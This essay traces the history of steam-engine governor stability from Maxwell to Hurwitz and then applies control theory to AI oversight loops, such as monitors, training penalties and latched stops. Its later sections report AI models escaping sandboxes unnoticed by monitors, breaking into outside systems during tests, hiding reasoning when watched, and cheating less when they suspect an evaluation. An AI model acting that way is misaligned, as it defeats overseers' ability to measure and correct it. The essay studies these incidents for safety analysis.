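More oil resistance, a heavier flywheel, lighter balls and more droop all help to satisfy the condition. If a builder halves the droop of an engine that is only just stable, he has to double *b* or *I*, or halve *m*, to keep it from hunting. At zero droop the left side is zero, so no dashpot or flywheel is big enough to prevent hunting. Trinks's rule that oil damping needs no minimum droop therefore applies to any droop above zero, but not to zero.

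A dashpot slows the sleeve of an isochronous governor but cannot make it stop at the right place, because the governor balances only at the set point. When the engine loses part of its load, it speeds up, and the balls move outward, closing the valve. The valve should stop where the steam supply matches the new load. But at that moment the speed is at its highest, well above the set point, so the balls keep moving outward and the valve keeps closing. By the time the speed has fallen back to the set point, the valve is much too far closed, so the speed keeps falling and the same thing happens in the other direction.

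With droop, the speed needed to hold the balls rises as they move outward, so they can come to rest while the engine is still running slightly fast. This small lasting error in speed lets the valve stop closing sooner, and with enough damping the engine settles.

The droop has to be large enough to prevent hunting at every load. A steam throttle changes the flow much more for each millimetre of movement when it is barely open than when it is nearly wide open. The gain is therefore highest at light load, which Trinks gives as a common reason why an engine hunts in only one part of its range.

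Operating engineers who received an isochronous governor from an enthusiastic inventor often had to restore the droop. Trinks reports that they found oil dashpots necessary, and that these often had "stabilizing springs" hidden inside. Such a spring pushes back harder the further the sleeve moves, so each sleeve position again has its own speed.

A later device, the compensating dashpot, supplied droop only while it was needed. The dashpot typically connects the governor to a spring. During a quick movement, the oil in the dashpot cannot escape fast enough, so the spring is compressed and resists the movement of the balls, and the governor behaves as though it had a large droop. Oil then leaks slowly through a passage, the spring relaxes, and the speed gradually returns towards its set point. Trinks thought the device deserved wider use wherever a temporary variation in speed was acceptable.

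Power stations had a separate reason to keep some permanent droop. Alternating-current generators that feed the same network have to run in step, and Trinks explains that only a drop in speed with load can divide the load between them. If two machines each have a droop of 3 per cent, a fall in their common speed makes both governors open their valves by a definite amount, and each engine takes its share. Two isochronous machines would not divide the load in any fixed way, because each could carry any part of it at the same speed.

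## What makes a corrective loop oscillate?

Steam engineers fixed unstable governors by trial and error, one engine at a time. The early mathematical work on the problem came from people who used more delicate machinery. According to Bissell, the Astronomer Royal, George Biddell Airy, showed in 1840 that a regulator for keeping a telescope pointed at a star could become unstable. Maxwell took up the subject because an electrical experiment required a coil to turn at a constant speed.

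In his 1868 paper, Maxwell considered what happens after something disturbs a steadily running machine. The disturbance may grow or die away without oscillating, or it may oscillate with swings that widen or shrink. It may also combine several of these motions. In a good governor, every part of the disturbance dies away, with or without oscillation.

Each part of the motion has the form *e*ⁿᵗ, where *t* is time and *n* is a root of an equation whose coefficients depend on the masses, resistances and forces in the machine. If *n* is real, that part fades when *n* is negative and grows when *n* is positive. Roots can also come in pairs, *a* ± *b*√−1, which Maxwell called "impossible" roots. Such a pair produces a swing, *e*ᵃᵗ cos(*bt*), whose rate depends on *b*. The swing fades if *a* is negative and grows if *a* is positive.

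Maxwell remarked that inventors usually overlooked the "impossible" (complex) roots because they thought only about the action they had designed. An inventor who strengthens a governor expects it to remove errors faster, and it does up to a point, beyond which the machine begins to oscillate.

### Jenkin's dancing governor

Maxwell's example was a governor with adjustable regulating power that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments. Successive adjustments made the regulation faster and faster, until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

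In Jenkin's design, a piece that turns with the main shaft presses outward on the rim of a loose wheel. A spring cancels a constant part of the pressure, so the friction on the wheel depends on how far the speed exceeds a lower limit. The friction turns the wheel one way, and a hanging weight pulls it the other way. As the wheel turns, it tightens or loosens a brake on the shaft.

At the set point, the friction balances the weight, so the wheel can rest in any position. The brake can therefore hold whatever setting the load requires, and the shaft always returns to the same speed, without droop. But the speed can overshoot, as it does with an isochronous Watt governor, because the brake keeps tightening as long as the shaft runs too fast.

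The swings die away if

(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*)(*Y*/*B*) > *G*/*B*

Here *M* is the moment of inertia of the machine, and *B* is that of the loose wheel and the parts that move with it. *F* is the friction torque per unit of excess speed. *Y* is the viscous resistance to the wheel's movement per unit of its speed. Maxwell increased *Y* by hanging the weight in a thick liquid. *G* is the braking torque on the shaft per unit of angle that the wheel turns.

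So *G* is the gain of the brake. If *M*, *B* and *F* all equal 1, the condition becomes (1 + *Y*)*Y* > *G*, and Maxwell's equation for the roots becomes *n*³ + (1 + *Y*)*n*² + *Yn* + *G* = 0. Solving it for several values gives the table below, in which the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Liquid resistance *Y* | Brake gain *G* | (1 + *Y*)*Y* | What a disturbance does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Each swing is 58% as wide as the one before |
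| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | The swings keep the same width |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Each swing is 39% wider than the one before |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Each swing is 36% as wide as the one before |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | Almost nothing is left after one swing |
| 10 | 1 | 110 | No swings, but a slow return |

With *Y* at 0.5, doubling the gain from 0.5 to 1 makes the governor oscillate. Doubling the liquid resistance as well steadies it at the higher gain. Without the liquid, the wheel would keep turning and tightening the brake after the shaft had returned to its proper speed. The liquid slows the wheel as the error shrinks.

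Too much liquid delays the correction, as too much oil does in a dashpot. A disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size in 2.3 units of time when *Y* is 3, but takes nearly 9 when *Y* is 10.

Jenkin's governor gives some support to Routh's textbook remark that a governor's defect is acting too quickly, because it oscillated when it regulated more rapidly. But it regulated more rapidly because it had more regulating power. Under Maxwell's condition, a stronger brake is dangerous only if the damping does not increase with it.

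The friction *F* also drags on the shaft directly, in proportion to the error in speed and without the wheel's delay. This explains how Jenkin's governor could be steady with no droop, even though a Watt governor with no droop and only viscous friction always hunts. Without the direct drag in Maxwell's equations, no amount of liquid can stop the swings.

### Vyshnegradskii's rules

Few factories used anything like Jenkin's governor. Vyshnegradskii, who taught engineers in St Petersburg and later became Russia's minister of finance, analysed a steam engine whose governor moved the valve directly. Åström, in *Governors and Stability Theory*, gives the condition he published in 1876 as

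*bJ*/*m* > 2*F*/ω

Here *b* and *m* are again the governor's viscous resistance and the mass of each ball, *J* is the flywheel's moment of inertia, and ω is the engine's speed. *F* is now the torque of the load, not Maxwell's friction.

Åström draws four design rules from it, which match those for the spring-loaded governor. Heavier balls, less governor friction, less flywheel inertia and less "non-uniformity" each make the engine less stable. Non-uniformity is η, the measure of droop in the spring-loaded governor's condition. The equations in Sotomayor, Mello and Braga's *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System* imply that it equals ω/2*F* in this model, so the two conditions have the same form.

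Builders had sensible reasons to break all of these rules. For example, stiff valves called for heavy balls, and a small flywheel was cheaper. Sotomayor and colleagues likewise link the unreliable governors of the mid-nineteenth century to improvements in engineering design. Each change could be an improvement by itself and still bring the engine closer to hunting.

Vyshnegradskii also gave engineers a way to see how close an engine was to instability. He chose units that reduced his equation to *z*³ + *xz*² + *yz* + 1 = 0, so two numbers, *x* and *y*, describe any engine of this type. Bissell reproduces Vyshnegradskii's chart, on which the position of the point (*x*, *y*) shows how the engine will respond. The engine is stable if *xy* is greater than 1, but just above that limit it still swings many times before it settles. At *x* = *y* = 3 all three roots equal −1, and none produces a swing.

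### Speed and stored energy

In this model, higher speed alone makes an engine steadier, which counts against the claim that engines hunted because they ran faster. Raising ω while everything else stays the same makes 2*F*/ω smaller, so the same condition becomes easier to meet.

In practice, a builder who raises the speed usually changes the power and the flywheel too. An engine turning at speed ω against a load torque *F* delivers a power *P* = *F*ω, and its flywheel stores an energy *E* = *J*ω²/2. Substituting these into Vyshnegradskii's condition and rearranging gives

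*E*/*P* > *m*/*b*

Both sides are times. *E*/*P* is how long the energy in the flywheel could carry the load if the steam stopped. At full load it is half of Trinks's *T*ₛ, the time an engine takes to reach full speed from rest. *m*/*b* is the time viscous resistance would take to slow a freely moving ball to about 37 per cent of its original speed. The flywheel has to be able to carry the load for longer than the balls would take to slow by that much.

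This form is derived from the model, not measured on real engines. Suppose each ball has a mass of 20 kg and the resistance is 10 newtons for each metre per second, so *m*/*b* is 2 seconds. The table compares three engines with this governor, all working against the same load torque and geared so that the governor's spindle turns at the same speed in each.

| | Slow engine | Same engine at twice the speed | Fast engine with a lighter flywheel |
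|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutions a minute | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Power, *P* | 50 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| Flywheel inertia, *J* | 8,000 kg m² | 8,000 kg m² | 2,000 kg m² |
| Stored energy, *E* | 158 kJ | 632 kJ | 158 kJ |
| *E*/*P* | 3.2 s | 6.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Outcome | Settles | Settles | Hunts |

Doubling the speed doubles the power but quadruples the stored energy, so the second engine has twice as much stored energy per unit of power as the first. The third engine runs no faster than the second, but it hunts because it has only half as much stored energy per unit of power as the first.

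High speed could still cause hunting if builders chose flywheels only to smooth out the jerks within each revolution. If a flywheel has to absorb surplus energy equal to 20 per cent of the work done in each revolution, and the builder lets the speed vary by 2 per cent, the flywheel must store five revolutions' worth of work. That is enough to carry the load for 5 seconds at 60 revolutions a minute, but for only 1 second at 300. With the governor in the example, such an engine would hunt at any speed above 150 revolutions a minute.

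So a fast engine with the smallest flywheel that keeps it smooth may well hunt where a slow one would not. We can't tell from the mechanics how often nineteenth-century builders chose flywheels this way.

The gearing between the engine and the governor does not appear in the condition, so the model gives no reason to expect a faster governor, such as Porter's, to make an engine hunt. But the model leaves out static friction, so it cannot explain the sticking joints on Porter's stone-dresser, and an engine that meets the condition may still swing if its valve sticks.

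### Small disturbances and large ones

Vyshnegradskii derived a condition for a governor to settle after a small disturbance, and conjectured that the same condition would prevent lasting swings after a disturbance of any size. *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) describes the dispute that followed. In 1885 the French engineer Henri Léauté showed that governors with dry friction could keep oscillating. Vyshnegradskii's condition ignored dry friction, so the Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky cited Léauté's result against him and called for a rigorous proof.

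In the 1940s, Aleksandr Andronov and A. G. Maier used Vyshnegradskii's full equations, including the dry friction, to prove that an engine described by those equations will settle from any starting state if it meets his condition.

Other governors, and other models of Watt's governor, do not always behave so well. *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System*, by Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, models the full geometry of the swinging arms but leaves out dry friction. It finds that, for some combinations of damping, load and flywheel inertia, the engine can either settle or oscillate forever, depending on how it starts.

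Kuznetsov and colleagues use the term "hidden oscillation" for a lasting swing that a small disturbance from a steady state cannot set off. They report such swings in a model of a Watt governor that works through a servo motor. An engine like this could stay steady when an operator tests it with small changes of load, then hunt after a large one.

### Correcting for the rate of change

In the 1890s some builders used inertia governors, which responded to how fast the speed was changing as well as to the speed itself. An inertia governor has an extra weight that can turn a little relative to the shaft. When the shaft accelerates, the weight lags behind and pushes on the valve gear before the speed has risen far. Åström notes that the Swiss engineer Aurel Stodola could raise the gain significantly with such a governor.

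This works because the engine accelerates in proportion to the surplus of steam, which depends on how far the valve is from its correct position. A push proportional to the acceleration is therefore proportional to the valve's error, and it moves the valve towards the correct position. Droop also steadies the engine, but the inertia weight leaves no lasting speed error because it stops pushing once the speed is constant.

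Trinks shows that an engine with enough of this inertia can be stable even when its droop is zero or negative. Negative droop means that the engine runs faster at full load than at no load. Manufacturers advertised this heavily between 1892 and 1905, but the advertisements then disappeared. Generators working in parallel needed some droop anyway, and Trinks found that in an engine with a droop of 2 to 4 per cent, the extra weight slowed the governor as much as it helped.

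Engineers now call a response to the present error *proportional* action and a response to its rate of change *derivative* action. Jenkin's wheel added *integral* action, because its position depended on errors that had accumulated over time. PID control combines all three. Bissell credits the engineer Nicolas Minorsky with showing how to combine them in 1922, in a study of automatic ship steering.

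### Correcting on old evidence

A governor measures speed continuously, but in many other loops someone measures, corrects and then waits before measuring again. A simple calculation shows how delay affects such a loop.

Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, and let the gain *k* be the fraction of the measured error that each correction removes. If the measurement is up to date, the next error is

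*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*)

If each correction is *k* times the current error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. When *k* is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks without changing sign, and when *k* is exactly 1, a single correction removes it. When *k* is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, but by less each time. When *k* is above 2, each error is larger than the one before.

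Now suppose the evidence is one step old, so that each correction responds to the previous error:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − 1)

To solve this, one looks for errors that change by the same factor λ at each step. This requires λ² − λ + *k* = 0, or

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*))/2

For *k* up to 1/4, both values of λ are positive and less than 1, so the error settles smoothly. Above 1/4, the quantity under the square root is negative and the error oscillates. The amplitude of the oscillations changes by a factor of √*k* at each step, so they shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

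The table follows an error of 8 units that suddenly appears at the first step.

| Gain *k* | Errors with up-to-date evidence | Errors with evidence one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, 1.9, 1.4 | 8, 8, 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 | 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |

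A gain of 1 is ideal when the evidence is up to date, but when the evidence is one step old, the error swings in a cycle that repeats every six steps and never dies away. At the third step the error is already zero, but the correction is based on the old reading of 8 and pushes the error to −8.

Older evidence lowers both limits further. When the evidence is two steps old, the error settles smoothly only for *k* up to 4/27, or about 0.15, and the swings grow once *k* exceeds about 0.62. The limits depend on how many corrections the loop makes before the result of the first arrives, so getting evidence sooner raises them and correcting more often lowers them.

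Suppose an operator corrects a machine once an hour, using hour-old readings and a gain of 0.7. The error swings but eventually dies away. If the operator corrects every half hour at the same gain, still using hour-old readings, each reading is two corrections old and the swings grow. If the operator instead gets the readings immediately and still corrects once an hour, the error settles without swinging.

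A delay does not always cause lasting hunting. In Trinks's analysis of relay governors, a fixed loss of time at each reversal of the motor prolongs the swings, but they eventually end, unlike the swings caused by friction.

### Routh, Hurwitz and the working engineer

Maxwell could find the complete condition only for equations up to the third degree. A governor that combined Jenkin's design with one by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, led to a fifth-degree equation. Maxwell found two conditions it had to meet but could not prove they were enough, although people had already built and used the governor.

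In 1875 Cambridge University set the stability problem as the subject of its Adams Prize, with Maxwell as one of the examiners. The winner was Routh, whose method tests for stability without finding the equation's roots. It uses the coefficients to calculate a short list of numbers, and if they are all positive, every disturbance dies away.

Stodola met the same problem in 1893 with a water turbine described by a seventh-degree equation. He took it to his colleague Adolf Hurwitz, a mathematician in Zurich, who soon produced a criterion. In 1911 Enrico Bompiani showed that Hurwitz's criterion was equivalent to Routh's. According to Åström, neither Routh nor Hurwitz had known that the French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the problem in the 1850s.

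Most people who built and ran engines knew nothing of this work. Åström quotes Bennett's judgement that for many years the stability conditions hardly spread beyond the scientific circle of Maxwell, Thomson, Airy and Siemens. Trinks complained that British and French scientists published in the proceedings of astronomical and philosophical societies, which practical engineers did not read. Maxwell had also written about special governors for instruments, which had little in common with those on factory engines.

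Stodola did more to reach engineers. He published Hurwitz's criterion, without the proof, in an engineering journal in 1894. The criterion later appeared in Max Tolle's German textbook on engine regulation, which went through three editions between 1905 and 1922. When Trinks published a book on the subject in 1919, he knew of no other substantial one in English. He described good governing as "a game of getting there first with the lowest terminal velocity" and included the full equations, but admitted that designers ignored them because learning to use them took much longer than building a governor and trying it.

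## Which AI oversight loops work like a governor?

The calculation with delayed corrections uses only a gain and a delay, so it applies to any process that repeatedly measures a result and corrects it. AI companies run several such processes on their own systems. An *oversight loop* measures an AI system's behaviour, compares it with a standard, intervenes if the two differ, and then measures again.

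Comparing an oversight loop with a governor requires matching their parts. The regulated system corresponds to the engine, and the sensor to the whirling balls. The loop also has a set point, a lag, and an *actuator* that makes the correction, as the steam valve did.

### Five loops and their parts

The regulated systems here are mostly large language models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT. They learn from huge amounts of text and write their answers a word or part of a word at a time. An *agent* is a model that also acts, for example by running programs or sending messages.

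| Loop | Regulated system | Sensor | Set point | Actuator | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering inside a running model | The model's internal activity as it writes | A detector that reads this activity | A target level for one pattern of activity | A push added to the activity | Under a second to several seconds |
| Safety penalty during training | The model in training | A program that scores its outputs | A permitted rate of harmful outputs | The penalty, which changes the model | Minutes to days |
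| Monitor on an agent | The agent at work | A second model that reads its actions | A limit on a suspicion score | Blocking, human review or shutdown | Seconds to minutes if it checks first, hours to days if it checks later |
| Company changes after incidents | The company's models and the tools around them | Incident reports and searches of records | The company's view of acceptable risk | New safeguards or restrictions | Weeks to months |
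| Pause between model generations | The succession of models | Tests of each new model | The standard for going ahead | Holding back or releasing the next model | Weeks to months |

The lags for the first three loops are estimates from the way the loops work, and real systems may fall outside them.

Steering changes the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. The simplest method applies the same adjustment all the time. This is not a feedback loop because nothing measures the result, and Edmund Lee's windmill sails were not one for the same reason. Steering resembles a governor only if a detector keeps measuring the pattern and changes the adjustment in response.

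A safety penalty lowers a model's score for harmful outputs during training, and the training procedure then changes the model to improve its score. Some methods also adjust the penalty, raising it while harmful outputs exceed a limit and lowering it when they fall below it. The size of such a penalty depends on accumulated errors, like the position of the wheel in Jenkin's governor.

Monitors are usually AI systems too. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically have one advanced agent review another's actions and the written reasoning in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the monitor's findings can trigger automated safeguards or a human review. The lag depends on when the monitor reviews an action. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes Claude,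 distinguishes monitoring after the fact from interventions that block an action.

Companies can take much longer to notice a problem than to act on it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, so nobody could respond to it for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

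Corrections can come faster once people know about an incident. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its own tests had acted against real people outside them. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work since then on security, monitoring and the isolation of its test systems.

### Self-releasing loops and latched stops

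A loop can hunt by itself only if it both tightens and releases the correction in response to its own measurements, as Watt's governor did. A *latched stop* stays in force until someone releases it, so it cannot hunt by itself.

In an invented example, a company wants its agents to make no more than 10 unauthorised attempts a day to open restricted files. The number of daily attempts rises by 1 each day when the agents work freely and falls by 2 each day when a restriction is on. The restriction switches on when the reported number goes above 10 and off when it goes below 10, but the reports are two days old.

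The number passes 10 and reaches 12 before the restriction switches on. It then falls below 10, but the restriction stays on for another two days and takes it down to 6. The agents work freely again, the number climbs back to 12, and the cycle repeats every nine days. In general, if the number rises by *a* per day, falls by *b* per day and the reports are *d* days old, it swings between *a* × *d* above the limit and *b* × *d* below it.

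With a latched stop, the number also reaches 12, but then it falls to zero and stays there, so there is no hunting. The stop may still have come too late or be stricter than necessary, and it may keep a useful tool out of service.

Suppose, however, that a manager sees several weeks without an attempt and releases the stop after 30 days, although nobody has dealt with the cause. The number climbs from zero to 12 in 12 days, and the stop engages again. If the manager does the same each time, the cycle repeats every 42 days. The manager is now part of a slower loop, which oscillates because the manager takes a quiet period under the restriction as evidence that the restriction is no longer needed.

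Automatic steering and adjustable training penalties can therefore hunt without human involvement. So can a monitor that tightens and loosens restrictions as its suspicion score rises and falls. A monitor that shuts an agent down until an engineer restarts it is a latched stop, so it cannot hunt on its own. A company's new safeguard usually stays in place until people decide to relax it, so any hunting involves their decisions. A pause that lasts until a model passes its tests also works as a latched stop if someone has to approve the release. If the pause ends on a fixed date regardless of the test results, the release is timed and involves no feedback.

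### Sensors, actuators and delays in hazard analysis

Engineers in safety-critical industries study accidents as failures of control. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model, describes a system as a structure of controllers and the processes they control. Engineers use STPA, a method based on STAMP, to find ways a control action could become unsafe. A controller may fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it is not needed, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.

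*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a human controller overseeing a system that contains an AI. The actuators include changing the AI's standing instructions, adding safeguards to the interface that programs use to reach it, using another AI to manage it, and shutting it down. The sensors observe either the AI's behaviour or the wider system. Network faults can delay both the measurements and the corrections, and a software update may have to pass through teams of people.

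The human controller may also be too slow. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller who cannot react in time has to predict what the AI will do, and those predictions may be poor. An inertia governor also acted before the speed had risen far, but it used a simple physical relation between surplus steam and acceleration.

They describe a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. People sample both flagged and unflagged messages to estimate its error rate. To correct the agent, they can add terms that should raise a flag or exclude terms that should not. If they miscalculate the error rate, they may make it flag too much or too little. Even a correct diagnosis may not help, because they do not know the gain, meaning how strongly the agent will respond to a correction, and one new keyword could change how it judges everything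 else.

The same example includes the manual release of a stop, in which the controllers take a faulty agent out of service, wrongly conclude that it is safe, and put it back. Barrett and colleagues also describe organisations relaxing safeguards after a period without accidents, which may have been due to luck. Relaxing safeguards this way could start the slow loop of stopping and releasing, but they present it as a possible cause of accidents and did not measure how often it happens.

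STPA can show where a loop might fail, but it does not calculate whether the loop will settle. Barrett and colleagues also restrict their analysis to systems in operation, leaving out training and AI systems that improve themselves. Their analysis therefore applies more to monitors and company safeguards than to training penalties.

### A shared stability budget

Eslami and Yu (2026) give a calculation closer to Maxwell's in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They consider an AI agent that controls a physical system and can change how it does so while running. The agent takes the governor's place, whereas the overseen AI systems in the table take the engine's. The result is still useful for oversight because an automated overseer might also retune itself, switch between methods and wait for evidence.

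They start with a system in which disturbances die away at a rate γ if the agent changes nothing. Each change the agent makes can use up part of this margin. In their simulations, what remains is

λ = γ − *L*ρ − βτ − (ln ν)/*T*

Here ρ is how fast the agent adapts its settings, and τ is the total delay. *L* and β measure how strongly the system reacts to ρ and τ, respectively. *T* is the time between switches from one control arrangement to another, and ν is the largest factor by which a switch can multiply the disturbance. If λ is positive, the system is sure to settle. The full condition also subtracts a term for how fast the agent revises its goals, and counts switches of method separately from changes to the controller's structure. In the simulations, every switch changed both the method and the structure.

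| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate, ρ | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Delay, τ | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| Time between switches, *T* | 4 s | 0.4 s |
| Margin at the start, γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching and reconfiguration | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left, λ | 0.217 | −4.662 |
| Outcome | Settles | Grows without limit |

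Both control arrangements were stable on their own, but switching rapidly between them helped make the system unstable. Similarly, an overseer that alternates between two sensible sets of restrictions could do worse than if it used either one alone.

The terms add together, so a delay that is harmless in one system can be too long in another. With slow adaptation and switching, the margin falls to zero at a delay of about 0.12 seconds. At 0.20 seconds, there would be no margin even if the agent never switched.

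A negative margin removes the guarantee of stability but does not prove that the system will become unstable, because Eslami and Yu's condition is deliberately cautious. Their unstable example also changes all three quantities at once, so it does not show which one caused the instability. They admit that constants such as *L* and β may be hard to estimate for a language model. They also note that different agents may control different terms, in which case no agent can check the whole budget alone. A company could have the same problem if one team retuned its monitors while another changed its restrictions.

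To limit switching, they suggest *hysteresis*, using one threshold to start an intervention and a different one to end it. Suppose a restriction starts when a suspicion score reaches 60 and ends when the score falls to 40. If the score can change by at most 5 points a minute, at least four minutes must pass between switches. With a single threshold at 50, small fluctuations could turn the restriction on and off repeatedly.

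### The case for feedback during self-improvement

Some researchers expect AI systems to design better versions of themselves over many rounds, which is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. An AI whose goals are *aligned*, meaning that they match what its makers intended, could drift away from those goals as it changes. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents feedback as the remedy for this drift.

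The post compares alignment to sending a rocket to Mars. If engineers could choose only the launch angle, tiny errors would grow into a miss of millions of kilometres. Real rockets arrive because they measure their course and correct it along the way. The post argues that an AI likewise need not begin with perfect values if its developers can keep detecting and correcting deviations. They would not need an exact model of its development either, because a simple controller can often manage a far more complicated system.

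The sensors would be tests of behaviour and methods for reading a model's internal workings, and the actuators would include further training and steering. At a minimum, developers would have to know that increasing a correction moves the model in the right direction. The post warns that long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable, but developers could pause the AI after each round to test and correct it before it continues.

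Pausing the AI between rounds reduces the effect of lag. Steam engineers could not do this, because an engine kept running while its governor responded. In the calculation with delayed corrections, a gain of 1 produced endless swings when corrections used old evidence and none when they used current evidence. Waiting for the test results before starting the next round keeps the evidence current, provided the tests reveal the error and the AI accepts the pause. According to the post, a mostly aligned AI can be expected to cooperate.

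Its commenters were less confident. One objected that people have at best a vague idea of the set point and no reliable way to measure how close a model is to it. With a clear set point and a reliable measure, the commenter added, developers would not need control theory, because they could adjust the model's internal settings step by step until it reached the set point. But those adjustments would also form a feedback loop, in which the size of each step is the gain and steps that are too large overshoot.

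The lack of a reliable sensor is harder to answer. AISI tested whether models could escape an isolated computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. In the least protected environment, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

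These objections count more against the hope that feedback will keep AI aligned than against the warning that it may hunt. A loop can hunt even around a badly chosen set point. If a company sets a poor limit for its suspicion score, delayed corrections can still make the score swing around that limit. A faulty sensor can instead hold the system steady at the wrong value, and nobody would notice that failure by looking for swings.

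Another commenter argued that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so control theory offers a framework at best. Others pointed out that the theory's usual methods assume smooth change, while an AI may suddenly gain an ability that changes how it responds to every correction. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that control engineers work from explicit equations, which a system that learns from data does not provide. "Stability" also has a different meaning in some AI research, where it describes results that hold up when the data change.

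Without equations, developers cannot calculate a safe gain in advance, but they can begin with small corrections and watch the response. Porter had no equations for his stone-dresser either, and he could still see whether it hunted. Sudden changes between model generations are the more serious problem, because a correction that worked on one generation may be much too strong or too weak for the next.

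One commenter thought the post had also misread the pessimists. The commenter wrote that pessimists mainly fear an AI that has the wrong goals from the start and cooperates only while it is weak, rather than small errors that grow. A governor does not help with that, because it depends on the valve still working when the engine becomes more powerful.

### Do AI agents already hunt?

*The Engine Hunts*, a blog post on islam.ninja, applies the governor comparison directly to AI agents and says that their hunting "has already started". It supports this with imagined examples and no measurements.

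In one of them, a customer-service agent orders a replacement for a late parcel. The order takes 45 seconds to go through, and meanwhile the agent writes an apology, creates a discount code and schedules another message. After 15 seconds the customer reports that the parcel has arrived. The mistake is believable, but it isn't hunting, because the agent acts on old information and never corrects itself. The post itself describes the agent as having no governor.

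The other example is closer. A coding agent repairs a failed test and breaks another part of the program, then repairs that and introduces another fault. This would be hunting if the second repair undid the first and the agent then made the first repair again, but a series of new faults is not necessarily a swing around a set point. A developer could check the agent's record of changes for repairs that were undone and then made again.

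The post also considers the objection that steam does not plan, whereas a capable model might learn when to act and when to wait. It replies that observing oneself takes time, so a self-governing agent would always be correcting an earlier state. That means there would be a lag, but a lag does not cause hunting if the corrections are small enough.

### How AI differs from steam

Unlike a steam engine, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reports from AISI's findings. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which left the monitor less to read.

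Limited evidence suggests that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, though suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without that statement and 53 per cent with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

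Anthropic reviewed audit transcripts and found that in 43 per cent of them, Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Suppose a company allowed a cheating rate of 10 per cent, and its models cheated in 7 per cent of tests but 34 per cent of real tasks. The company would relax a safeguard that it ought to tighten, and the loop might settle at that weaker setting without any hunting. This difference between tests and real use weakens the comparison with a governor, because the theory of governors assumes that measuring the speed does not change it. It can also lengthen the lag, because a company with unreliable tests has to wait for evidence from real use, which may take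 months to find.

An engine could spoil the work by running too fast or too slow, but with an AI safeguard, errors in one direction can also be more serious than errors in the other. A safeguard that is too strict blocks useful work, while one that is too loose may permit a serious crime. A company may therefore choose to be stricter than its best estimate requires, so a sharp tightening after an incident is not necessarily an overshoot. An observer can't tell whether it is one without knowing what level of restriction the company was aiming for.

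When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the comparison with a governor is less useful for recognising overshoot, but lag does more harm. In the example of the restricted files, a company that could never tolerate more than 10 attempts a day would have to set its limit at 8, because the number rises by 2 before the restriction takes effect. If its reports were only one day old, it could set the limit at 9. With a longer lag, the company has to restrict more work that is harmless in order to stay safe.

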